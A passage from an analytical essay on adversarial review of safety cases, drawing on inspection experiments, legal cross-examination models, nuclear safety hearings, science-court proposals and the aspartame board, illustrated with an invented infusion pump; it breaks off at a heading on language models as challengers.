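Lanubile and Visaggio (1997), in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, ran an independent replication with the original researchers' materials and found no evidence that scenarios helped. They reported difficulty adapting the materials to people with different skills and a different culture, which may explain the result, but the advantage may also never have been as general as it looked. Lanubile and Calefato (2004), in *Assessing the Impact of Active Guidance for Defect Detection*, separated the assignment from the instructions by giving 43 graduate students either a focused checklist or a reading scenario. Both assigned the reader a perspective on the document, but only the scenario explained step by step how to proceed. The groups were equally effective, and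 the students preferred the checklist.

Taken together, the inspection experiments suggest that reviewers don't need detailed instructions. The case for giving reviewers different areas to cover is better, though the failed replication weakens it. A pump company could reasonably ask one challenger to examine the sensor evidence and another to examine the ward conditions, and let them decide how to do it.

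The results on meetings are more consistent. In the student experiment and at Lucent, teams found some new faults in the meeting but lost about as many that a member had noted while reading and never reported. Lanubile and Visaggio also found that meetings did not raise the detection rate. This supports having challengers send their doubts to a recorder beforehand. It does not make the meeting between proposer and challenger pointless, because Porter and Votta kept the people who wrote the documents out of the room, and safety reviews hold meetings largely so that those people can answer.

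### What the opposition costs

*Uncovering hidden profiles* found a trade-off like the one from 1986, when better plans came with weaker acceptance. The devil's advocacy teams made better decisions but had more affective conflict (friction and dislike between members), which might make those decisions harder to carry out.

For a safety case, weaker acceptance can do harm or good. The pump's engineers have to rerun the bench tests and perhaps replace the sensor, and they may do that badly if they think the challenger was only trying to embarrass them. But ready acceptance is no advantage if the pump is dangerous. None of these experiments followed a group long enough to see whether annoyed members carried out their decisions worse.

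De Dreu and Weingart conclude that the benefit of disagreement breaks down quickly as conflict becomes more intense. Their meta-analysis of working teams found that disagreement about the task was associated with poorer performance and lower satisfaction. Most of the underlying studies are correlational, and failing teams have more to argue about, so poor performance may partly cause the conflict. Still, disagreement that helped students for an afternoon may not help colleagues who argue every week.

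Time is another drawback. The devil's advocacy groups in Stone and colleagues' experiment were slower than the dialectical inquiry groups. Every objection takes time to answer, even if it turns out to be wrong, and the experiments offer almost no evidence on this point. Mitchell and her colleagues counted reasons without checking them. All four measures that Porter and Votta report concern faults found, so a reviewer who reported ten real faults and fifty imaginary ones would score as well as one who reported only the ten real ones.

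Suppose, as an invented example, that the pump case contains ten real flaws. A cooperative reviewer raises five objections, of which four are right. A challenger raises twenty, of which seven are right. The challenger finds three more flaws but also raises thirteen false objections instead of one. If each false objection takes two days to refute, the company needs 24 extra days, or eight for each additional flaw. That is worthwhile if one of the three flaws could kill a patient, but too long if all three concern definitions. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, each false objection would also block the claims above it until somebody refuted it.

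An experimenter could measure this by recording every objection and having independent experts judge which are right. Until someone does, managers can count the flaws a challenger finds but won't know how many of the challenger's objections are wrong.

### From student groups to safety cases

None of these experiments used a safety case. It is unclear whether anyone has compared adversarial with cooperative review of a safety case containing real or planted flaws, but controlled trials seem to be rare in the field. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) reviewed twelve proposals for calculating confidence and found some empirical assessment for only two. The proposers usually offered a worked example with a plausible answer. The trials of the DiaSAR review software measured how easy it was to use.

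The existing experiments therefore have to stand in for a direct test, and they do so unequally.

| Experiments | Task | How a safety-case review differs |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocacy against consensus | Write a business strategy | The document exists already, and reviewers have to find what is wrong with it |
| Nemeth's second experiment | Suggest solutions after reading scripted messages | The challenger can ask for evidence and respond to the answers |
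| Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2002 | Choose what further information to seek | The authors collected their evidence long before the challenger arrived |
| Torpedo premortem | List risks in a technical plan | Nobody has the true list of hazards to mark the answers against |
| Software inspection | Find faults in a requirements document | Many flaws lie in the step between two true statements |

The business experiments are probably the weakest guide. Judges rated the strategies, and they may have preferred plans that showed signs of debate. The students also had little to lose. An engineer who has spent three years on a pump and promised it to hospitals by March has far stronger reasons to defend it. That might make a devil's advocate more necessary, or it might make the engineer more resistant to criticism than anyone in a laboratory experiment has been.

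Software inspection is closer to safety case review, because reviewers read a technical document and researchers could count the faults they found. But a requirements document of 24 or 31 pages, partly in tables, is much easier to search than a safety case that cites hundreds of test reports. Reviewers can also find an inconsistent data type by following a procedure, whereas they need knowledge of hospital wards to notice that a bench test gives little evidence about use on a ward.

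A direct test would be practical, though not cheap. Researchers could take a safety case, plant twenty flaws in it, and give it to teams of three engineers for a day. Half the teams would have instructions to help the authors and half to refute the case. The researchers would count both the planted flaws that each team found and its false objections. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of teams needed on each side for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *δ*, when the scores of teams on the same side typically vary by *σ*:

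$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

If teams' scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and the duty to refute raises the share of flaws found by 10 points, researchers would need 36 teams of three in each group, or 216 engineers in all, to detect the effect reliably. With six teams in each group, they could reliably detect only a difference of about 24 points. The replication with professionals at Lucent had six teams in total, split among three methods.

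Planted flaws have a drawback too, because whoever plants them decides what kind of mistake counts. The torpedo trial suggests that researchers could instead give reviewers old safety cases for systems whose faults came to light later, and see who finds the faults. They would have to disguise the cases well, because many safety engineers would recognise one like Nimrod's.

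## Cross-examination and partisan evidence in legal procedure

Courts in England and the United States have relied on organised opposition for centuries. In an adversarial trial, each side gathers its own evidence and questions the other side's witnesses, and a judge or jury who took no part in gathering the evidence decides the case. In an inquisitorial trial, the usual form in continental Europe, the judge leads the questioning.

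*Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (Damaska, 1975) compares how continental and adversarial trials treat witnesses. The continental judge reads a file on the case beforehand, lets the witness tell the story with few interruptions, and then asks questions. The lawyers may add questions at the end, but by then the judge has covered most points. In an adversarial trial, each party calls its own witnesses, often after preparing them in the lawyer's office. The opposing lawyer then cross-examines them to show that they are unreliable or to draw out facts that help the opposing side, while the judge mostly listens.

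Both arrangements can mislead. A judge who has read the file has already begun to form a theory, which invites confirmation bias, while one who comes to the case fresh can keep an open mind for longer. But a witness who rehearses with a lawyer may start to remember what the lawyer hopes to hear, a skilled cross-examiner can make a truthful witness seem unreliable, and a fact that neither side wants to raise may never come up.

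### When rival parties reveal the truth

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined lawyers' frequent argument that a contest between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. They found that when parties can hide evidence but can't forge it, a decision-maker who knows enough may not need a contest. Suppose a regulator knows that the infusion pump's makers have measured how much drug drains past a stopped motor when the bag hangs high, but the makers submit nothing about it. The regulator can assume the worst possible result. Makers with any better result would gain by submitting it, so only makers with the worst result stay silent, and the regulator's assumption is correct.

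The reasoning fails if the regulator has never thought about bag height, because it can't infer anything from a missing test it doesn't know to look for. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition doesn't generally protect an uninformed decision-maker either. A rival manufacturer might attack the pump on every other point but keep quiet about bag height, because its own pump has the same fault. Competition helps when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition for full disclosure in this kind of model is that, whatever the truth is, someone who can disclose it wants it known.

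In the review of a safety case, the challenger wants any bad test result to come out but often has no access to it, because the company ran the tests and keeps the logs. The challenger cannot expose the result unless the company has to open its files or answer questions.

Cross-examination is a partial substitute for access to evidence. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) models a party that may have withheld evidence and an opponent who questions it to show this. The questions sometimes expose real concealment and sometimes make an honest party look dishonest. In an invented example, a regulator is ready to approve 100 safety cases, 30 of which conceal a serious problem, so it would make 30 mistakes. A challenger who wants rejections will choose the questioning that makes as many cases as possible look at least as likely as not to conceal a problem. Suppose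 24 concealing companies and 24 honest ones fail the questioning, and the regulator rejects all 48. It then approves 6 bad cases and rejects 24 good ones, which is still 30 mistakes.

Fluet and Lanzi's remedy is re-examination, in which the witness's own side asks further questions to repair the damage. If this works for 15 of the honest companies and only 5 of the others, the mistakes fall from 30 to 20. The proposer's right of reply in a safety review serves the same purpose. Even with re-examination, parties have less reason to gather evidence if an opponent is likely to discredit it, so a company might run fewer tests.

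Fluet and Lanzi count both kinds of mistake equally, as a court deciding between two private parties might, but a safety regulator would not. Approving 6 dangerous pumps and delaying 24 safe ones may be much better than approving 30 dangerous ones, so even one-sided questioning could be worthwhile.

### Why two advocates may search harder than one investigator

Even if nobody hides anything, someone has to look for the evidence. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explain why two partisans may do this more cheaply than one neutral investigator. Their argument is about pay, and a simplified version applies to the pump.

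Suppose hospitals already use the pump on adult wards. The regulator would withdraw it if evidence showed a hidden fault, and allow it on children's wards if evidence showed unusual reliability. If both kinds of evidence turn up, or neither does, nothing changes. Each search costs 1 unit and succeeds with probability *x*. The regulator can't see how hard anyone has looked, so it pays only when the decision changes.

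An investigator who runs one search changes the decision with probability *x*. An investigator who runs both succeeds only if exactly one search finds something, which has probability 2*x*(1 − *x*). The second search therefore adds

$$2x(1-x) - x = x(1-2x)$$

to the chance of payment. If *x* is 0.3, that is only 0.12, because the second search sometimes cancels the first. The regulator must offer about 8.3 units to make the second search worthwhile, which comes to an average payment of 3.5 units for work that costs 2. If *x* is 0.5 or more, no payment is large enough.

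Now suppose the regulator hires one advocate for withdrawal and another for extension, and pays each only if it takes the decision that advocate argued for. An advocate who searches wins with probability 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, and one who doesn't search never wins. A prize of about 4.8 units is enough to make searching worthwhile, and the average payment to the two together is 2 units, which equals the cost of their work.

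This advantage depends on paying by outcome. If the regulator could check each piece of evidence and pay for it directly, one investigator would search for evidence on both sides at the same average cost of 2. The advocates in the example also have equal chances of success. If the advocate for withdrawal has no access to the company's logs and finds a fault only 2% of the time, the chance of winning falls to 0.02 × 0.7, or 1.4%, and the prize must rise to about 71 units. A small fee for an outside challenger who sees only the published case may therefore lead to very little searching.

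Unequal access also distorts what the regulator sees. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares a court that weighs the most favourable evidence from each side with a court that averages a neutral sample, and finds that neither is always better. Suppose test scores for the pump are spread evenly between 0 (dangerous) and 1 (safe), with a true average of 0.5. The company runs 20 tests and submits the best result, while the challenger can afford only two and submits the worst. On average, the best of 20 is about 0.95 and the worst of two about 0.33, so a regulator who averages the two submitted results arrives at about 0.64.

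Access to hired experts can be just as unequal. Granato, Callister and Pang (2026) studied American securities cases in *Expert Asymmetry*. They argue that the defence's advantage in experts is probably unavoidable in class actions, and that this is a reason for courts to appoint their own experts.

### Experiments with mock trials

In 1972 John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind tested whether adversarial presentation protects against a judge's prior bias. College students decided whether a man in a tavern brawl had used lawful force in self-defence. The researchers had led half the students to expect that he was guilty. All the students heard the same 50 short statements of fact, 25 favouring each side. In the adversarial version, a prosecutor and a defence counsel each read out the statements for their own side, while in the other version one person read out all 50. The students with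 no prior expectation reached similar verdicts either way. Those who expected guilt were significantly less likely to find the man guilty when they heard two speakers than when they heard one.

Damaska accepts the result but doubts that it bears on finding the truth. The students were apparently meant to accept the statements they heard as true, so they had no evidence to test, and the exercise resembled closing arguments more than the questioning of witnesses. The researchers also had no independent way to tell whether the man's violence had been lawful, so the students who followed their bias may have been right. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that dividing a presentation between opponents can weaken a judge's first impression.

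The same team then studied the search for evidence in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973). They had 104 first-year law students act as lawyers in a similar case. Each student could buy facts on five occasions, at a price that rose with the number bought, and then chose which facts to pass on to the judge. Some had to win for a client and earned more for a favourable verdict. Others had to help the judge reach a fair decision, and the verdict did not affect their pay. The researchers also controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts each student bought favoured that student's side.

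Advocates searched harder than neutral lawyers only when the evidence was going against them. Those with 25% of the facts in their favour and an advocate on the other side bought an average of 27.5 facts, compared with 17 for advocates with 75% in their favour. If each side presented only the facts that helped it, the weaker side would present about 6.9 and the stronger about 12.8, so the weaker side would supply about 35% of what the judge heard. Lind and colleagues measured about 36%, although only 25% of the facts the lawyers discovered favoured that side.

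| Share of discovered facts that favoured client A | Share the judge heard from two neutral lawyers | From A's advocate and a neutral lawyer | From an advocate on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 25% | 33% | 36% |
| 50% | about 50% | 60% | about 50% |
| 75% | about 75% | 88% | 64% |

Cooperative review of a company's safety case resembles the third column, since the company argues for approval and the reviewer doesn't argue for either side. When the evidence was balanced, that arrangement tilted the record towards the advocate by ten percentage points, and adding an opponent removed the tilt. When the evidence for the client was strong, an opponent made the case look weaker than it was, which in a safety review would delay a good product.

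When the evidence was mostly bad for the client, an opposing lawyer did not help. The client was favoured by 36% of the facts the judge heard, compared with 33% when the other lawyer was neutral. That difference means little with only eight pairs of students in each of those conditions. But the finding suggests that an opponent would not stop a company with a dangerous product from searching hard for the few favourable results.

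Lind and colleagues see some value in this distortion. If the first facts that turn up are unrepresentative, extra effort by the weaker side corrects for bad luck. If they are representative, that effort gives the judge too favourable a picture of the weaker side. The judge heard about 18 to 20 different facts under every arrangement, so opposition changed the mix of facts but not the amount. The students also bought from the same pool at the same prices, so the experiment leaves out the advantage a company gets from its own test records.

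In a 2000 study, Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and colleagues compared inquisitorial and adversarial procedures in an experiment where the party who deserved to lose knew a discrediting fact. A referee controlled the questioning in the inquisitorial version, while in the adversarial version the two parties asked the questions and the referee only listened and decided. When the fact was entirely private, the inquisitorial referee uncovered it more often and decided more accurately, but the adversarial version did better when the opponent had a clue about it. This suggests that a challenger who doesn't know what to ask about can't replace an investigator with the power to question everyone.

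Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* used a mathematical model to argue that the adversarial procedure is better even if the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the two parties. Block and Parker (2000) tested this in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, using the rounds of their experiment in which the decisive fact stayed hidden, and found that the inquisitorial referees were more accurate. The adversarial referees tended to divide the disputed sum evenly. A regulator who partially approves a pump because both sides sounded plausible would be making the same kind of compromise.

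Arguing a side can affect the advocate too. Nemeth's devil's-advocate experiments concerned the audience, while *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) reviews how people in an adversarial role shift their interpretation of the evidence towards the side they represent. A company that uses its challenger's private opinion as a neutral second view should therefore ask for that opinion before assigning the role.

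### The core-cooling hearings

In January 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, opened a public hearing on a single safety system, emergency core cooling. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, this system has to cover the fuel with water again within a minute or so. Otherwise the metal tubes that hold the fuel overheat and burst, and the core may melt.

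The commission's confidence in these systems came almost entirely from simplified computer calculations. In late 1970, engineers at its Idaho test station tested a small model, and escaping steam swept the emergency water out through the broken pipe. The model was too unlike a real reactor to show that a real system would fail, but the computer programs had predicted that the model would work. In June 1971 the commission adopted interim criteria for judging the systems, which every reactor already running or awaiting a licence could satisfy.

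The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, challenged the criteria. Daniel Ford, a recent economics graduate, and Henry Kendall, a physicist, led the challenge. Kendall later admitted that, when the group first wrote about the problem, he was unsure of the basic differences between the two main types of water-cooled reactor. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a sympathetic account from the period, explains that the group could still compete because it knew the physics behind the calculations and because a weakness in any one part of the commission's case would weaken the whole.

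They found such a link in the assumption that the core would keep its shape during an accident. At Oak Ridge, one of the commission's laboratories, experimenters had heated fuel rods, which swelled, buckled and ruptured hundreds of degrees below the peak temperature the criteria allowed. The commission stopped funding those experiments in June 1971. William Cottrell, Oak Ridge's director of nuclear safety research, protested that "no one really knows what will happen in a reactor core" after a loss of coolant. Ford, Kendall and a colleague visited the laboratory that November, found that its scientists largely shared their misgivings, and left with a supply of the commission's documents. They knew what to ask about before the questioning began, like the better-informed opponents in Block's experiment.

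*Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974) lists the other participants: the commission's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, a consortium of eighteen electricity companies, and sixty citizens' groups that acted together and relied on the Union for technical advice. The citizens' groups cross-examined witnesses for the staff and the manufacturers, and Ford testified in August 1972. The transcript of oral testimony ran to 20,000 pages, and the written documents ran to about as many.

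The doubts that emerged came largely from the commission's own experts. Morris Rosen of the regulatory staff held that existing computer programs could not predict what would happen after a large break in the pipe that returns cooled water to the reactor. Ford told the hearing that he was astonished by how many people within the nuclear community disagreed with the official position. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards avoided such exposure. In *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972), it told the commission's chairman that the public should receive its advice only as written consensus reports, which would not include disagreements among its members.

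The Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff presented its final views in April 1973, in the *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973), and the commission announced new criteria that December. The new criteria lowered the maximum calculated temperature of the fuel tubes from 2,300°F to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), limited how much of the tube wall could oxidise, and specified in more detail how companies had to do the calculations. These rules were stricter, but fell far short of the halt to new licences that some opponents wanted.

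The hearing showed that, as the challengers argued, the commission had claimed more than its evidence supported, but could not show whether the cooling systems worked. When engineers in Idaho later simulated pipe breaks in a small working reactor, the fuel stayed cooler than the approved calculations predicted, so the challengers had probably been too pessimistic about the cooling systems. In 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over the older commission's regulatory work, began to accept more realistic calculations.

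The procedure also lacked an independent judge. The hearing board consisted of commission employees, and the commissioners who made the final rule led the same agency that had issued the interim one. Advocates of a "science court" wanted neutral judges for disputes of this kind. American courts did not insist on a full adversarial process. In an opinion in the Environmental Law Reporter (1973) about another dispute over reactor fuel, the court said a sound procedure would ideally include a clash of experts and "some right of cross-examination", but it accepted a less demanding process as adequate.

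### Sizewell B

Britain's public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B reactor, in Suffolk, had a more independent chair. Sir Frank Layfield, a planning lawyer, heard evidence for about 340 days between January 1983 and March 1985. Objectors could cross-examine witnesses for the Central Electricity Generating Board, which wanted to build the reactor. Layfield also had a barrister, the counsel to the inquiry, who tested evidence and represented neither side. That gave the inquiry an inquisitorial element that the American hearing lacked.

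The government refused to pay the objectors' costs at the Sizewell B inquiry, so volunteers and small organisations faced a state-owned company with its own engineers and a full legal team. Frank Layfield, the inquiry's inspector, recommended approval, and the government gave its consent in 1987. A separate body, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, decided whether the safety case justified a nuclear site licence. The objectors began questioning the safety case before the inspectorate had finished assessing the design.

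## The science court and its trials

The core-cooling hearing had cross-examination but no independent judge. Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran an industrial research laboratory, had already proposed in 1967 that scientists with no stake in a dispute should judge it. He called this the Institution for Scientific Judgment, but journalists called it the science court, a name its supporters could not get rid of.

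### Kantrowitz's proposal

Kantrowitz was concerned with "mixed decisions", in which a government must act on a question that is partly scientific and partly moral or political before scientists agree. According to *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010), he distrusted the usual committees of scientific advisers because their members often had preconceived ideas and answered to nobody. He wanted to separate the scientific part of the decision from the rest, stop people from judging a position they had argued for, and publish the results. In 1975 he added cross-examination and a standing group of distinguished judges to his proposal.

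Kantrowitz also proposed that any scientist who tells the public or officials what the facts are on a policy question should be ready to answer questions in public, including from expert opponents (quoted in Field, 2000, *Pursuing Transparency through Science Courts*). The rule leaves policy decisions to others. A physicist can estimate how many cancers a nuclear plant will cause, but has no special authority to say how many a country should accept in return for the electricity.

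In 1976 the Ford administration set up a task force chaired by Kantrowitz. Its members included Allan Mazur, a sociologist at Syracuse University who had arrived at nearly the same idea on his own. Their interim report, published in the journal *Science* that August, set out a procedure and proposed trying it on real disputes.

### One session as planned

Suppose a state must decide whether to allow a high-voltage power line past some farmhouses, and experts disagree about whether its electric and magnetic fields harm people. The court invites interested groups to bid to argue each side and picks one for each, much as a government agency picks contractors. Case managers run the two cases, and a referee keeps order. The task force suggested that the referee be a scientist advised by a lawyer, so that scientists would stay in charge of the procedure.

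The judges are established scientists from neighbouring fields. For the power line, they might be a physiologist and a statistician who have never worked on electric fields. Nobody who researches the disputed question or has an evident bias can serve.

Before the hearing, each case manager writes down the factual statements that the case depends on, and the opponent accepts or challenges each one. The opponent would probably accept "The line will run at 765,000 volts" but would challenge "Living beside the line for five years raises blood pressure." "The line should go somewhere else" is not allowed, because it is a statement about policy. The referee tries to settle challenges by getting the two sides to agree on better wording.

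The public hearing covers whatever is still in dispute. Each case manager presents evidence and cross-examines the other. The judges then publish a report that lists the unchallenged statements, gives their findings on the challenged ones, and identifies those with too little evidence for a finding. They can suggest research to fill the gaps, but they make no recommendation about the line.

About 250 people attended a meeting on the plan at Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976. The anthropologist Margaret Mead, the plan's most famous critic, came to the meeting and ended up endorsing a trial. By January 1977 the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had also endorsed a trial, but Jimmy Carter became president that month and the full-scale trial never took place. Mazur (1993), in *The Science Court*, blames the new administration's different priorities. Kantrowitz thought that elected officials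 did not want to lose the freedom to state the scientific facts as they liked.

### Mazur's power-line exercise

*Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values* (Mazur, Marino and Becker, 1981) describes Mazur's attempt to find out whether a referee could persuade hostile experts to write down claims that the other side could test. He tried it by letter during a real dispute over power lines in New York State. Andrew Marino and Robert Becker, who worked at a veterans' hospital in Syracuse, had argued at public hearings that the lines were dangerous. Mazur asked them and four experts on the other side for lists of disputed facts. Only Marino and Becker wrote one, so the other experts' role was to criticise it.

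The original list claimed that the fields can cause biological effects in people, that they are likely to, and that nobody can show such effects to be harmless. The critics replied that these claims were vague and impossible to refute. Disproving the first would require ruling out every conceivable effect, and the second did not define "likely".

Marino and Becker then wrote a second list, which stated that people exposed to a 765,000-volt line of a specified design for as little as five years would be more likely to differ from unexposed people in growth, stress, bodily functions and behaviour. They gave eighteen examples of what to measure, from height to short-term memory. A researcher could now refute the claim by comparing exposed and unexposed people.

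The revised claim still had a loophole, because it did not say how many of the measures had to differ. Suppose the line is harmless and a researcher tests all eighteen, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{18} \approx 0.60$$

Real measures of health overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5%. One of the critics also pointed out that if no difference appeared on these measures, Marino and Becker could always propose more. He wanted a complete list fixed in advance.

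The exchange also corrected a misunderstanding. Marino and Becker had believed that one opponent thought biological effects from weak fields were impossible, but he told Mazur that he did not. The two sides had been arguing since 1974 without real direct contact.

Mazur called the exercise largely successful. That seems fair for the wording of the claims, but the exercise did less to reduce the disagreement. Of the four opposing experts, one still thought the revised claims almost impossible to judge, two found them specific enough to reject, and one did not comment. Mazur published the account with Marino and Becker, though he says he acted independently of them during the exercise.

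The experts who thought the lines were safe then refused to debate. One called the adversary approach "anti-science". Others feared that a debate would lend credibility to Marino's arguments, or that an untried court might contradict established bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences. Mazur met the same reluctance in every trial of this kind from the side that was winning the policy fight, which had to be prodded to take part, while the losing side was eager to do so.

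Kantrowitz later ran hearings at Berkeley and Dartmouth on the chemicals that leaked at Love Canal in New York State and on the "Star Wars" missile defence plan. The hearings resembled college seminars, except that participants could not discuss policy. Mazur reports that audiences found them educational, but neither he nor Kantrowitz compared their conclusions with those of an ordinary panel.

### The Minnesota offer

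The science court's best chance of a real trial came in Minnesota, where two electricity cooperatives were building a power line across the west of the state. MinnPost's *In the 1970s some Minnesota farmers were very upset about a plan* (2020) recounts that farmers fought the line at government hearings and in court, then turned to more confrontational methods when those failed. There was violence at the construction sites. In 1977 Governor Rudy Perpich tried to organise a science court, but it never met, according to Banks's *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect* (1980).

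The dispute fits Mazur's pattern. A protesters' newsletter from December 1977, held by the Minnesota Historical Society, called for a science court and a halt to construction. The cooperatives had already won at the hearings, and a science court could have delayed the line or perhaps stopped it. But the court was not clearly in the farmers' interest either. They objected to the compulsory purchase of their land, and some also objected to nuclear power and the conduct of officials. A court confined to health effects could not have considered any of these objections. The Minnesota line also carried direct current, whose fields do not alternate like those in Mazur's exercise, so the two sides would have needed a new list of facts.

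### The aspartame board

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held something close to a science court on the sweetener aspartame, which it had approved in July 1974. Objectors agreed in November 1975 to put their concerns to a Public Board of Inquiry, but the FDA then suspended the approval and postponed the board because its investigators had found some of the manufacturer's studies questionable. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, university pathologists then reviewed twelve studies and found few discrepancies, if any, that would significantly affect the results, and the FDA was satisfied with three more studies.

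The board of three university scientists finally met in January 1980. According to Diabetic Gourmet, a consumer website, it concluded that aspartame did not cause brain damage, but that the evidence did not rule out brain tumours in rats. It therefore recommended against approval pending further research. UPI (1987) reported this as a 3–0 vote to ban aspartame, although the sweetener was not on sale at the time.

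Arthur Hull Hayes, who had been FDA commissioner for less than three months, approved aspartame in July 1981. Three of the six members of the team set up to advise him, all of them statisticians, thought the manufacturer had not proved safety with "reasonable certainty". Hayes cited additional data from a Japanese study. A later GAO audit, *Food and Drug Administration*, found that the agency had followed its approval process adequately and found no evidence that anyone had pressed Hayes to approve. Those findings concern the procedure and give little indication of whether he read the rat data correctly.

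Hayes's written decision, FDA's *Aspartame* (1981), has a section on how often rats of the strain used in the studies develop brain tumours without aspartame. To take an invented example, six tumours among 300 treated rats would be alarming if one in 300 were normal, but not if six in 300 were. A science court could have given a separate finding on this background rate. It could not have said how much remaining doubt is compatible with "reasonable certainty", because that depends on how bad it would be to approve a harmful sweetener or to keep a harmless one off the market. The board's recommendation combined the two questions. Still, the commissioner had to publish his reasons for rejecting it, which an official who ignores a confidential adviser does not have to do.

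### The objections

Before the Leesburg meeting, Earl Callen, a professor, wrote to *Science* that separating facts from values would not be so easy. Soon after the meeting, Barry Casper argued in the same journal that choosing which questions matter is itself a political judgement. An official report issued under Vice President Gore in 1993 gave this difficulty as the main reason the science court idea had withered. Mazur considers the objection a red herring. He accepts that values colour all human discourse and asks only that the experts remove the blatant ones. He says it was always possible to ask whether the chemicals at Love Canal had made the neighbours ill without discussing what to do for them.

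Mazur is right about how a question should be worded, and Casper is right about how it gets chosen. The Minnesota farmers could have agreed on a neutral question about blood pressure and still lost, because they wanted to ask whether the state needed the power line. The task force assumed that other institutions would handle such questions. But if only the health question gets a formal hearing and a published report, politicians may treat it as the whole dispute.

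Other critics feared that a verdict would end the debate too early. Some compared the plan to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and two political scientists, Albert Matheny and Bruce Williams, thought a fair hearing might make its conclusions seem more valid than they were and limit later inquiry. The task force had written, "We have no illusions that this procedure will arrive at the truth", and expected findings to change as evidence changed. The aspartame verdict did not end the debate, since Hayes overturned it the following year, but the risk is probably greater when officials like the verdict.

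Richard Talbott pointed out that anyone who understands a technical dispute well enough to judge it has probably already formed a firm view. Kantrowitz's answer was to choose judges from neighbouring fields, who would know somewhat less but be more neutral. How much less they would know depends on how specialised the dispute is.

Critics also complained about the cost, and an expensive procedure favours the richer side. Field cites a notorious FDA hearing, run like a trial, on whether peanut butter should contain 87.5% or 90% peanuts. It lasted over ten years and produced more than 7,700 pages of transcript. The task force wanted a public grant to cover the costs of the first case. That would have helped poorer objectors like those at Sizewell, who had to pay their own way, but it would have paid only for arguing the case, not for research. A five-year comparison of people living near power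 lines costs far more than a hearing, and whoever can afford such studies largely decides which statements are backed by evidence.

Mazur eventually proposed dropping the judges. The claims still in dispute at the end of his trials had always been ones that the available data could not settle, so a panel could only have reported that they were unsettled. He thought it was enough for a referee to help the two sides write down what they agreed and disagreed about. Field is less sure, because people may not bargain seriously unless they face someone with the power to rule against them. Both could be right, since the threat of a ruling can be useful even if the judges rarely have much to decide.

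### Later proposals

Later writers have proposed different judges. Jurs wants Congress to create a federal court for cases that depend on complex science. Its judges would make binding decisions in lawsuits, so it would be closer to a specialised patent court than to Kantrowitz's plan. In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk instead proposes keeping the disagreeing scientists but having ordinary citizens hear them. She rejects the strict division of facts from values and considers the original plan elitist because only scientists took part.

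In April 2017 the physicist Steven Koonin proposed in the *Wall Street Journal* that a red team of scientists should criticise a major report on climate change and a blue team defend it, under a commission that would identify where they agreed and disagreed. Scott Pruitt, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, took up the idea, but the exercise never happened. The design was much like a science court's, but Pruitt had already said that he did not believe carbon dioxide was a primary contributor to global warming, and many climate scientists suspected that the exercise was meant to manufacture doubt. The Team B episode had shown the risk of letting people who dislike an official estimate help to choose its critics.

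### What a safety-case review could borrow

Mazur thought the most useful products of his trials were the list of facts that both sides accepted and the shorter list of those they still disputed. A safety-case review could produce both lists with only a referee and a few rounds of letters. The example below shows how three claims about the infusion pump might change during this process.

| Draft claim | Objection | Revised claim | Status |
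|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer: "The interlock is reliable" | No result could contradict it | "On mains power, the interlock stops the motor before the weighed dose exceeds the maximum by 1%" | Disputed, and weighing the fluid would settle it |
| Challenger: "The dose readings may be wrong" | "May" is impossible to refute | "The technicians read the dose from the pump's own flow sensor" | Agreed |
| Challenger: "Nurses ignore the alarm" | Which nurses, and how often? | "On a busy ward, nurses silence at least one alarm in ten without checking the pump" | Disputed, with no data either way |

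In this exchange, the challenger as well as the proposer has to write statements that could turn out to be false. Under the dialogue rules of Yuan and colleagues, only the proposer makes commitments, so a challenger can object in terms that no test could answer. A manager who reads the finished list can also see that, in the argument about the flow sensor, both sides agree on what the technicians did and disagree about whether it matters.

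The parties should agree before they start on which side loses when there is no data either way on a claim. In a safety review the burden of proof normally falls on the proposer, so the pump's makers would have to study alarms on a ward, add a safeguard, or have someone sign to accept the remaining uncertainty. The aspartame board and the commissioner had a rule, "reasonable certainty", but it was too vague to stop them from reaching opposite decisions.

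Safety reviews also have an advantage over the science court, because a regulator can refuse to approve the pump until its makers have answered every claim on the list. Mazur had no such power over the power-line experts. An outside reviewer of a product already on sale has no such power either, and the company may reasonably conclude that answering can only hurt it.

An "agreed" claim is only one that nobody challenged. If neither side has thought about how high nurses hang the bag, both may accept that "no drug flows while the motor is stopped", and its place on the list will make it look as if two opponents had checked it. Someone who took no part in the exchange, preferably with experience of working on a ward, should therefore read the agreed claims as carefully as the disputed ones.

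## Language models as challengers

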